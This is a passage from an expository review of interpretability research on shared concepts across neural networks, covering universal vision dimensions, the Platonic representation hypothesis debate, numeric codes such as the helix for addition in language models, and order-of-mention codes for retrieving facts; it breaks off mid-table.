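We can't analyze larger networks as completely, but we can ask which of their concepts recur in other networks. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this for 162 vision models, using 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they computed how similar its activations were for every pair of photographs, then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Every photograph has a score of zero or more on each dimension. Animals might score high on one dimension and red things on another.

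Because every model saw the same photographs, its dimensions can be compared with those of the others directly. The researchers paired off the dimensions of each two models to get the best overall match, and defined the universality of dimension $k$ in model $m$ as

$$U(m,k)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\left(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\right)$$

where $M$ is 162, $w_{m,k}$ is the list of scores, and $\pi(k)$ is the partner of $k$ in the other model. They then corrected the result for chance, since two lists of non-negative numbers always look somewhat alike. The 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even repeated analyses of the same model agreed only to about 0.84, so 0.54 is higher than it looks.

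Volunteers looked at the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what they had in common. They found no recognisable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped the photographs by the kind of object, alone or together with appearance. Dimensions based purely on appearance, such as colour or texture, were about equally common at all levels of universality. But removing a model-specific dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one.

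Neither architecture, amount of training data, model size nor accuracy explained how universal a model's dimensions were. Training task mattered in one comparison of 25 networks, which shared an architecture and training pictures but were each trained on a different visual task. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise had the least universal. Average scores for the task groups were all low, between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set of models.

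Models with more universal dimensions also predicted human similarity judgments better, with a correlation of 0.76, and did about as well for activity in the visual cortex of macaques. Mahner and colleagues suggest that brains and models both pick up structure in the visual world, but acknowledge that their models are biased towards tasks people find useful, which could explain some of the agreement. The photographs also mostly show a single object in the centre, so number and position had little chance to emerge as universal dimensions.

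Universal sparse autoencoders look for shared concepts more directly. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has one dictionary for one network. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single set of 6,144 concepts on three vision models: DinoV2, which learned from pictures alone, SigLIP, which learned from pictures with text, and a classifier called ViT. At each step they picked one model at random, turned its activations into a short list of active concepts, and used that list to reconstruct the activations of all three:

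$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left\lVert A^{(j)}-Z^{(i)}D^{(j)}\right\rVert_F$$

Here $Z^{(i)}$ contains the concept strengths computed from model $i$, $A^{(j)}$ contains the activations of model $j$, and $D^{(j)}$ contains the directions that represent the concepts in model $j$. Because each model has its own directions, a concept that is universal in this sense can have different coordinates in every model.

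More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three models. Another large group was active more often in two of the models than in the third. Concepts can be active equally often but on different images, so the researchers also counted how often a concept was active in all three models on the same image patch. For roughly the hundred most important concepts, this happened in 50 to 80% of the cases where one model had the concept active, and the share declined gradually for less important concepts. All three models shared concepts such as yellow, curves, the contrast between foreground and background, bolts, dog faces and the faces of animals in a group. Some geometric concepts were specific to DinoV2, and some textual ones to SigLIP.

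Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal, which seems to contradict Mahner and colleagues' result. But a concept that is active more often scores higher on their measure of importance and also has more chances to be active in all three models at once. This may explain part of the 0.63 correlation they report. The training also favours shared concepts because it rewards those that help to reconstruct every model. Only 23 to 38% of the universal concepts had a close match in a dictionary trained on one model alone. The method provides good evidence that shared concepts exist, but weaker evidence of how much of each model they make up.

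### The dispute over the Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' evidence concerned whole representations. They took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item they found its ten nearest neighbours in each model and measured the overlap:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\right|}{k}$$

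$N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in model A, and $n$ is the number of items. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the models even if the models have nothing in common. For CKA, the chance level grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to choose from, and researchers usually report the best pair. The remedy is to shuffle which caption belongs to which picture, repeat the whole procedure many times, and find the score $\tau$ that shuffled data rarely exceed. The calibrated score is then

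$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them. They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

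*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement is not only local. The study connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and found that more capable models shared more links, even after calibration. The trend flattened when the links also had to be similar in length. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the shared links in the models it studied, so the tree mostly repeats the local measure.

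Shi and colleagues also question the calibration. The threshold $\tau$ comes from the best-scoring pair of layers in shuffled data, and for CKA this threshold rises with the number of dimensions that a layer effectively uses. Subtracting it can therefore remove a real trend. In one family of language models, the subtraction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, but the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. They consider convergence of the overall geometry an open question.

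Another criticism is that the agreement between models may be only coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million. The share of neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. With more items to choose from, a vision model may match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when the researchers instead kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the items. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

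Shi and colleagues reply that the overlap fell at least partly because the sets were larger, since ten neighbours cover a much smaller region when there are more items. That is true, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets, so scale alone doesn't explain why the overlap between pictures and text nearly disappeared.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this largely to poor captions. With careful human descriptions of the pictures, the correlation between overlap and general knowledge was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they shortened the descriptions to about a tenth of their length. However, they used ten neighbours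 among 1,024 items, so their result supports a trend in coarse agreement but does not answer the objection about detail. The overlap between vision and language models also stayed well below the roughly 0.5 they measured within one kind of data.

Even a high overlap would not show which concepts two models share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about, so researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation. A vision model and a language model could group the same scenes together without sharing a concept of number or negation. Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation between overlap and skill at mathematical word problems, and Koepke and colleagues note that text encodes negation in a way that pictures do not.

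## Number: one geometry in several coordinate systems

Comparing whole representations cannot show whether a network has a general concept of number, so researchers have also studied number on its own. Their experiments need a finer division than counts and ordered numbers. A quantity is a count, such as the number of dogs in a photograph. A numeral is a symbol for a number, such as "52" or "fifty-two". A rank is a place in an order, such as August's place as the eighth month. The result of a calculation, such as 52 for 17 + 35, need not appear in the input.

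A network doesn't have to represent all four in the same way. For example, it might add perfectly and still miscount dogs. Most experiments use numerals and results because these are easy to vary in text, so findings about "number" usually don't cover quantity.

### A periodic code for numerals

Zhou and colleagues reported in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) that language models represent numerals partly by periodic functions, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a formula for this code. They studied the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three mid-sized language models, and proposed that the activation for a number $a$ is approximately

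$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top,\qquad B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. $B(a)$ is a list of nine values, and $C$ is a matrix of fitted coefficients that turns the list into an activation. The first value grows steadily with $a$. Each cosine and sine pair places $a$ on a circle that it goes round once every $T$ numbers. A circle combined with a steady climb makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and here four circles share one climb.

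For 52, the first value is 52 and the circles give the rest:

| Period | Place of 52 in the cycle | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 52 | 187.2° | −0.99 | −0.13 |

The period-2 circle separates even from odd numbers, and the period-10 circle gives the last digit. The period-100 circle would be enough to identify every number up to 99, but 52 and 53 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle and 180 degrees apart on the period-2 circle, so the shorter periods make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart.

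With this code, a model can add by the clock method that small networks use for modular addition, but with periods that suit decimal numbers. On the circle with period 10, 17 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180 degrees. These angles add up to 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is where 52 is on the circle.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J an addition problem and replaced the activation for one of its numbers with the helix's approximation for a different number. They then measured how much the score of the answer to the new problem rose. Inserting the real activation for the different number raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, the first nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

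On other tasks, the helix beat the principal components when the model had to subtract 23, but not when it had to multiply by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65), divide by 5 and drop the remainder, or solve $x-a=0$. The model's representations of numerals may therefore have further structure that those three tasks need. The researchers also fitted a new helix for each task, so these results are evidence that the tasks share a form of code, but they don't show whether it lies along the same directions in each task.

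### Similar waves, different usefulness

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the periods 2, 5 and 10 in a much wider range of systems: transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, and word vectors from before the transformer. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same periods, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

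But a periodic pattern in the activations doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's last digit from them. The researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory instead of using attention, on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and stayed at chance on the LSTM, even though the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger.

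A simplified version of an example from their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a network represents each number by a single value, its last digit plus $B$ times the rest, so that 52 becomes $2+5B$. If $B$ is 0, all numbers ending in 2 have the value 2, and a probe can easily separate the ten digits. If $B$ is 100, 52 becomes 502, 53 becomes 503 and 62 becomes 602, so the numbers ending in 2 are scattered among the others. The averages for consecutive last digits are still one unit apart, which keeps the periodic pattern as strong as before, but no linear probe can sort the numbers by last digit.

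Whether the readable version of the code appears depends on the training data as well as the model's design. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the periodic pattern survived but the probes fell to chance. The transformer had apparently learned the readable code from the contexts in which numbers appear. Under the right conditions, probes were nearly perfect in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The readable code therefore recurs across many networks, but not all those with the periodic pattern. Other experiments are needed to test whether it recurs across tasks within one network.

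### Nine numerals in different sentences

Hu and colleagues asked whether numerals keep the same arrangement when the sentence around them changes. They put the numbers 1 to 9, as digits and as English words, into sentences about quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparison, addition, multiplication, odd and even numbers, primes, and the number before or after another. They recorded the activation at the numeral, usually three quarters of the way through the network, in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 further trained on mathematics.

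In the mathematical model, most pairs of tasks had a subspace overlap below 0.2. The exceptions were mainly related tasks, such as naming the number before and naming the number after, which had an overlap of about 0.4. The canonical correlations, which allow for different directions, were mostly between 0.80 and 0.90, but were lower for odd and even numbers and for primes. The Procrustes disparity was very low across all four models, far below its value with shuffled numbers. Hu and colleagues conclude that the tasks share the relations between the numbers, but that these relations lie in a different subspace for each task.

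Nine numbers are a thin basis for this conclusion, especially for the canonical correlations. For these the researchers used individual sentences instead of averages, and with five sentences for each number, a task has 45 rows. For two completely unrelated tables with $k$ components and $n$ rows, the average squared canonical correlation is still

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

by chance. With 45 rows and 20 components this is 0.45, corresponding to a typical correlation of about 0.67. With 30 components it is 0.68, or about 0.83. The researchers kept as many components as they needed to explain 95% of the variance, and they give no shuffled baseline for these correlations. Much of the 0.80 to 0.90 could be chance.

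The disparity does have a shuffled baseline, so it is better evidence that the numbers have a consistent arrangement. But that arrangement may come from the input. In every task the activation belongs to the same token, such as "3", so it starts from the same embedding. Two tasks could share a geometry simply because both sentences contain a 3, however the model uses it. Comparing digits with number words would be a stronger test, because the tokens differ. The two formats occupied different regions in roughly parallel layouts, but the evidence for this is mainly two-dimensional plots.

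The small range also affects the directions within a task. In the mathematical model, the odd–even direction was almost perpendicular to the size direction, at 88.8 degrees, while the prime–composite direction was at 68.8 degrees to it. The odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5, so parity is uncorrelated with size in this range. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so a direction that separates them will partly follow size even if the model has no special link between primality and size.

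### One adder for sums, months and hours

A stronger test is to take a number from one task and see whether the model can use it in another. Feucht and colleagues, whose experiments on months are described above, did this in Llama-3.1-8B with four tasks: ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock. They found that the model answers "six months after August" by first computing an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving round the circle in which it arranges the months.

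Putting the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", regardless of the original question. Such transfers succeeded at least 40% of the time for all three kinds of calendar and clock question. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. In the opposite direction, an activation from "six months after August" made the model complete a sum with 14. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers after the transfer, so at this layer the model had not yet reduced the total to a month.

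The model often computed the right total even when it got the month wrong. It tends to fail at questions like "twenty months after October", but when the researchers moved the activations from such questions into a sum, the model gave the correct total (here, 30) 63% of the time. The error apparently arose when the model converted the total into a month.

Names of months and answers to sums have no words in common, so shared output words cannot explain these transfers. The researchers did not rotate anything to make the tasks match, although they did edit a subspace that combined the directions found for both. In a further test, they trained probes for the periodic code on sums alone and used the probes' directions to change the totals in the other three tasks. This worked, but only when the edit made the circles ten times their usual size, so the periodic directions may be only part of what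 the later layers use.

The tasks also share components. In the MLP of layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, write strongly into the subspace for the answer to a sum. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The 16 neurons that stood out for months and the 15 for weekdays were all among these 28. The evidence comes from one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July".

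In 2023, Gould and colleagues described successor heads, an earlier candidate for a shared component. These are attention heads that map a numeral, day or month to the next one. Going from Monday to Tuesday requires only the order of the days, whereas computing "six months after August" requires August to have a numerical value that the model can add. The shared neurons are therefore better evidence that ranks and numerals enter the same calculation.

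For other kinds of calculation, the evidence comes mostly from probes. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained a probe to read the hundreds digit of a sum in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tested it on other operations, where chance accuracy is about 10%. Its accuracy peaked above 80% on multiplication and between 60 and 70% on subtraction. The probe clearly transferred, but it read the activation at the last position before the answer, and Llama 3 has a separate token for every number up to 999. It may therefore have detected the model's preparation to write a token such as "523". Surprisingly, the probe also did better on multiplication than on subtraction, even though subtraction is more closely related to addition. Without interventions, it is hard to say why.

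### The same sums in text and in pictures

Juan and colleagues tested whether a model represents an arithmetic result the same way when both the operation and the input format change. They gave Gemma4-12B, a Google model that accepts text and images, additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99. Each problem appeared either as typed text or as a black-on-white picture of the same characters. Because the pictures showed numerals rather than objects to count, the experiment doesn't test how the model represents quantities it sees.

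For each of the four combinations, the researchers searched for a 22-dimensional subspace at layer 43 of 48, just before the model began its answer. Swapping activations within this subspace gave the new answer in 69 to 86% of trials. They then applied the subspace from one combination to another and measured the normalised recovery.

| Change between the two tasks | Recovery with the same directions | Recovery after rotation and rescaling |
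|---|---|---|
| Operation only | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| Text to picture or back, same operation | 53.2% | 91.4% |

Addition and subtraction therefore share most of their coordinates when the input has the same form, while typed and pictured problems share fewer. Recovery also varied widely around the 53.2% average. It was only 30% when the subspace came from typed additions and was tested on pictured ones, but 69% when it came from pictured subtractions and was tested on typed ones.

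The two columns measure slightly different interventions. For the first, the researchers used the directions from one task and the activations from the other. For the second, they calculated how the activation changes when one answer replaces another in the first task, rotated and rescaled that change, and added it along the second task's own directions. The 91.4% therefore shows that changes in a number can be translated from one task into the other, much as a measured value of authority could carry over in Shih and colleagues' experiment. It does not show that the original directions would have worked if turned slightly.

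The translation preserves geometry well. A rotation alone gave 71.8%, and adding a single scale factor gave the rest. Allowing any linear map, including ones that stretch or shear, raised the figure only to 96.3%, so the arrangements in the two tasks must have nearly the same shape. By the fitted scale, changes in pictures are about 0.65 times as large as in text. Random rotations recovered almost nothing. The researchers tested the fit on held-out problems, though the same answers could occur in both sets.

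For tasks that differed in both operation and input, they also combined two translations, one for each difference. The combination recovered 79.9%, compared with 80.7% for a translation fitted directly. This would be unlikely if each pair of tasks had its own unrelated correspondence.

Because all four tasks use the same ten digits for their answers, Juan and colleagues also split each subspace into nine output directions and 13 hidden directions. The output directions set the current digit, and the hidden directions have no direct influence on it. The researchers fitted rotations between the hidden directions on 80 numbers and used them to try to identify the other 20. The closest match was correct 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. However, 13 random directions with no influence on the digit scored 38.3%, so information about the number is spread well beyond the selected directions.

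Replacing the hidden part alone changed the whole answer to the intended one in only 3 to 6% of cases, because it mainly affects the second digit. Suppose the output part comes from a problem whose answer is 52 and the hidden part from one whose answer is 57. The model still writes 5 first, with almost the same probability as when both parts come from the problem with answer 52. After that 5, the most likely next digit is the one from the hidden part's answer, here 7, in 77.6% of such cases. When the model wrote the whole answer freely, it gave the hidden part's answer 69.2% of the time.

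The hidden part might therefore only prepare the second digit. When the two numbers were 52 and 67, the model wrote 57 in about half the cases, taking only the last digit from the hidden part. But the hidden part probably contains more than a last digit. Twenty numbers have at most ten different last digits, so a method that knew only the last digit would pick the right number at most half the time on average, well below 75.5%. The experiment shows that the model uses the last digit, but not that it uses the rest of the number.

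The pattern also appears when the model repeats a number, such as 43, instead of calculating it. The researchers compared the hidden part of the model's activations in this task with the hidden part in arithmetic, using one problem per number to keep the comparison fair. After alignment, they could match repeated numbers to calculated ones 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.9% between the arithmetic tasks. Before alignment, however, the pattern of distances agreed less well between repetition and arithmetic than between arithmetic tasks (a correlation of 0.52 against 0.63). They did not intervene on the hidden part in the repetition task. This part is perhaps best described as representing the number the model is going to write, whether it calculates or copies that number.

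The relation between neighbouring numbers also carries over between tasks. A rotation that moved each number to the next one in typed addition led to the correct next number in 65 to 70% of cases in the other three tasks. The rotation resembles what a successor head does, but it is a regularity in the geometry rather than a mechanism. When the researchers applied it inside the network, the model gave the complete next number as its answer only 9.5% of the time.

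Juan and colleagues repeated part of the study with Mistral's Ministral-3-14B. The hidden directions again had a common geometry, which identified 93% of the unseen numbers, but random directions identified 72%. When the hidden part came from a different number, the next digit matched that number in 38.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% otherwise. Swapping the full subspace had succeeded in only 30 to 40% of trials, so the subspace controlled less of the answer than in Gemma. The replication did not test whether an intervention made for text works in pictures, either directly or after a rotation, so that result comes from only one model.

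Llama and Gemma both have the periodic code, but Gemma relies on it much less. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 11 directions that best matched the code recovered 84% of the effect of swapping the whole subspace. In Gemma, 11 such directions recovered only 23%, even though the circles were visible in its activations. Steering numbers along the circles produced the intended answer in 52% of attempts in Llama, but only at about chance level in Gemma. The helix is well tested as an account of addition in a few models, but not as an account of how language models represent number in general.

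Multiplication may not follow the same pattern. In Gemma, the researchers found that its intermediate results affected the answer at different depths and that their subspaces changed from layer to layer, so they left it out of the main comparison.

### Counting dots

In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed vision networks pictures containing 1 to 30 black and white dots. They varied the number of dots and the proportion that were white, and controlled for dot size, total area and spread. None of the networks had been trained to count. Some were untrained, with random weights, and most of the others had learned to classify photographs.

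Even an untrained network can carry information about quantity. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, 7.7% of the units in one layer responded selectively to particular numbers of dots before training, and 5.7% after. A linear classifier using that layer could tell which of two pictures had more dots with 84.5% accuracy before training and 85.4% after. A probe for quantity can therefore succeed because of how an image network is built, even if the network has learned no concept of number.

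Training improved the classifier's accuracy when quantity and proportion conflicted. The classifier had to choose the picture with the larger share of white dots when the other picture had more white dots in total. It was right 49.9% of the time with the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6% of the time with the trained one. In all 12 designs tested, training increased the angle between the subspaces for quantity and proportion and reduced the overlap between the activations for different combinations of the two. Training without labels had the same effect, as did training on artificial images with enough structure.

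Cho and colleagues edited the activations to see what these changes do. Increasing the angle between the subspaces hardly affected how accurately a decoder could read the two quantities, but removing one quantity then reduced decoding accuracy for the other by less. Increasing the overlap lowered decoding accuracy and made removing one quantity more harmful to decoding the other. The researchers measured these effects on decoders they had added, so the results show how separable the information is but not how the network uses it.

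Separating quantity from proportion makes quantity more like a variable that other tasks could reuse. But the experiment contained no numerals, so it doesn't show that seven dots and the word "seven" share any representation inside a network. One of the 12 models had learned from pictures paired with text, but the researchers read its activations before the step that connects the two. Nikankin and colleagues came closer to testing this when they compared text and picture versions of counting, and they measured low overlap between the components involved.

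### Which kinds of recurrence hold

Whether number recurs depends on which tasks one compares. The table sets out the evidence for each of the five senses.

| Tasks | Information | Coordinates | Geometry | Causal role | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, months, weekdays and hours in text (Llama-3.1-8B) | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Addition and subtraction with the same form of input (Gemma4-12B) | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
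| Typed and pictured problems (Gemma4-12B) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Numerals in different sentences (four models) | Yes | Little overlap | Yes, perhaps because of the shared token | Not tested | Not tested |

Shared information and shared geometry have the widest support, while shared coordinates are common within text and weaker between text and pictures. This fits a network that represents numbers in a similar arrangement for different inputs, but not always along the same directions, and whose later layers can use those representations. The strongest evidence for shared components comes from one layer of one model.

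This evidence supports a reusable representation of numerals and arithmetic results, and in Llama also of ranks that the model can convert into numbers. It doesn't yet show that the representation extends to counted quantities. To test this, an experimenter could take the activation for seven counted dogs, substitute it for another number in a typed sum, and check whether the model adds seven.

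## Position: order of mention, place in an image, square on a board

Researchers use "position" for at least four different things. In the text "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", the token "Bob" has index 6 in the input if each word and each full stop is one token. The fact about Bob comes second in the text, which is its order of mention. Starting the text with "On Tuesdays" would raise the index but not change the order of mention. The other two kinds are spatial: an object's place in an image, and a square on a board, such as e4 in chess.

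### What designers supply and what training produces

A probe may find position in a network's activations only because the designers put it there. Attention compares tokens by their content, so a transformer given no information about order could hardly distinguish "Alice loves Bob" from "Bob loves Alice". Designers therefore add positional encodings. GPT-2, for example, has a separate list of numbers for every index and adds it to the token's own list at the input, so a probe could read the index even if all the model's weights were random.

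Most recent language models use rotary encodings instead. An attention head decides how much one token draws on another by taking the dot product of a query $q$ from the first and a key $k$ from the second. Rotary encodings first turn both vectors by an angle proportional to the token's index:

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)^\top(R_{n\theta}\,k)=q^\top R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the two indices, $\theta$ is the angle per token and $R$ is a rotation. The result depends only on the content of the tokens and the distance between them.

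Board games can supply position even more directly. A transformer version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, has one input slot for each of the 64 squares. The activation in the slot for e4 always belongs to e4, so showing that the network can tell e4 from e5 would reveal nothing new. The Othello network in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had to compute the board from a list of moves.

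| Kind of position | What the designers supply | What the network must still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Index in the input | The index, or the distance between tokens | Only how to use it |
| Order of mention | Token indices | Where one fact ends and the next begins, and how many came before |
| Place in an image | The row and column of each patch of the image | Which patches show an object, and how objects lie relative to each other |
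| Square on a board (Leela) | One input slot per square | How squares relate, such as which ones a bishop can reach |

A code is evidence of a learned concept only if it represents something in the right-hand column. To find such a code, researchers have to break the correlation between that property and the supplied position, for instance by putting filler between the sentences of a text.

### Facts by order of mention

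Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied how a language model finds a fact it has just read. Asked "What does Bob eat?" after the two sentences about Alice and Bob, the model could search for the fact about Bob, or it could work out that the question concerns the second fact and then retrieve what that fact says. Zhou presents evidence that models use the order of the facts, at least in short lists.

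The main tool is a steering vector. Zhou recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt for a question about one fact and for a question about another, and averaged the difference over many lists with different names and foods:

$$v^{p\to p'}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{C}\left[h(C,q_{p'})-h(C,q_p)\right]$$

$C$ runs over the $N$ lists, $q_p$ is the question about the $p$-th fact, and $h$ is the activation at one layer. Zhou calls $v^{p\to p'}$ the ordinal vector. Unlike Nguyen and colleagues' negation vector, it is added without rescaling and at a single token.

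The hypothesis behind it is that the activation is a sum of two parts, apart from a small error $\varepsilon$:

$$h(C,q)=c_C+a_p+\varepsilon$$

The first part, $c_C$, depends on the list. The second, $a_p$, which Zhou calls a fact address, depends only on the position in the list of the fact the question concerns. Switching the question from Alice to Bob then changes the activation by $(c_C+a_2)-(c_C+a_1)=a_2-a_1$, whatever the list contains. The change should have the same direction for any names, and it should reverse if Bob's fact comes first.

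Both predictions held in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. With new names, the change had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.93 with the ordinal vector. Reversing the facts gave cosines between −0.82 and −0.93. If the activation had represented the person instead, the reversal would have made no difference.

Early in training, order of mention makes almost no difference. Zhou repeated the test on saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. After 5 billion tokens of training text, the cosine between the two arrangements was +0.98, as if the model represented only who the question was about. By 42 billion tokens it was −0.61, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly. OLMo had positional encodings throughout, so they can't explain the change, and training must have produced the order code.

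Two of Zhou's tests suggest that the code does not count names or measure distance in tokens. The first gave one fact two subjects: "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person named but the subject of the second fact. In 96 to 99% of such cases, the activation was closer to the average for the fact's place than to the average for the name's place. The second test added filler to the lists so that order and distance predicted different answers. The models gave the answer predicted by order more often than the one predicted by distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

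The transfer test used lists of four facts, because with only two, any disturbance that changes the answer produces the other food. If a new list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth" and the question is about Petra, adding $v^{1\to2}$, which Zhou had computed from lists without these names or foods, should make the model answer "amaranth". For the ceiling, Zhou replaced the activation with the one the model produced when asked about Freya.

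| Share of intended answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector in new lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Ceiling for this test | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Six relations: vector from the same relation | 72% | 47% | 18% |
| Six relations: vector from another relation | 70% | 46% | 16% |
| Two subjects: vector chosen by counting facts | 65.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
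| Two subjects: vector chosen by counting names | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vector from lists, used in short paragraphs | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |

Random directions of the same length almost never gave the intended answer in new lists, so the normalised recovery is about 0.87 in Qwen, 0.56 in Gemma and 0.39 in Llama. Llama's figure is low at least partly because the ordinal vector, an averaged difference, apparently misses some of the model's order information. When Zhou transplanted a whole activation from another list instead, Llama answered with the fact in the corresponding place in 51.3% of trials, compared with 25.8% for the ordinal vector on the same prompts.

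The six relations were eating a dish, owning an animal, visiting a city, having a job, playing an instrument and playing a sport. A vector from one relation worked almost as well in the others, and the cosines between vectors from different relations were 0.79 to 0.96. These results show that the relations share both coordinates and a causal role. The relations have no answer words in common, so shared output words can't explain the results either.

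The tasks are still much alike, because every question asks the model to look up one part of a stated fact from another part. Zhou did not test whether the same vectors matter when a model has to say which food came second, or put events in order. The hypothesis is also only an approximation. The four average addresses explain 66% of the variation between questions about the same list in Qwen, 49% in Llama and 29% in Gemma. At the layer Zhou used in Gemma, the activation already contains much information about the answer.

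### Why order is not enough in long lists

The order code gets weaker as lists get longer. When the number of facts rose from four to eight, the ordinal vector's success rate fell from 75.6% to 33.7% in Qwen, from 48.4% to 21.1% in Gemma and from 20.1% to 7.2% in Llama. Zhou found that consecutive addresses get closer together later in the list. The distance between the seventh and eighth addresses was 0.13 to 0.44 times the distance between the first and second.

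Crowding of this kind should cause errors. Suppose random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts the activation, and the model reads the fact whose address is nearest. If the closest neighbouring address is at distance $d$, then

$$P(\text{wrong fact})\ \ge\ \bar\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. At a distance of $4\sigma$ this is 2.3%, and at a distance of $\sigma$ it is 31%. In Zhou's data, the distance to the nearest neighbour accounted for 82% of the variation in success within models.

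*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examines what a model does when order is unreliable. Earlier studies, which mostly used short lists, had concluded that language models find entities by an ordering ID, a tag for a group's place in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used up to 20 groups and proposed two further mechanisms. The lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

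Two prompts are enough to distinguish the three. The first is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The experimenter takes the activation at the last token of the second prompt and puts it into the first. The model's new answer depends on what that activation contains.

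| Mechanism | What the activation carries | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The group with Ann | ale |
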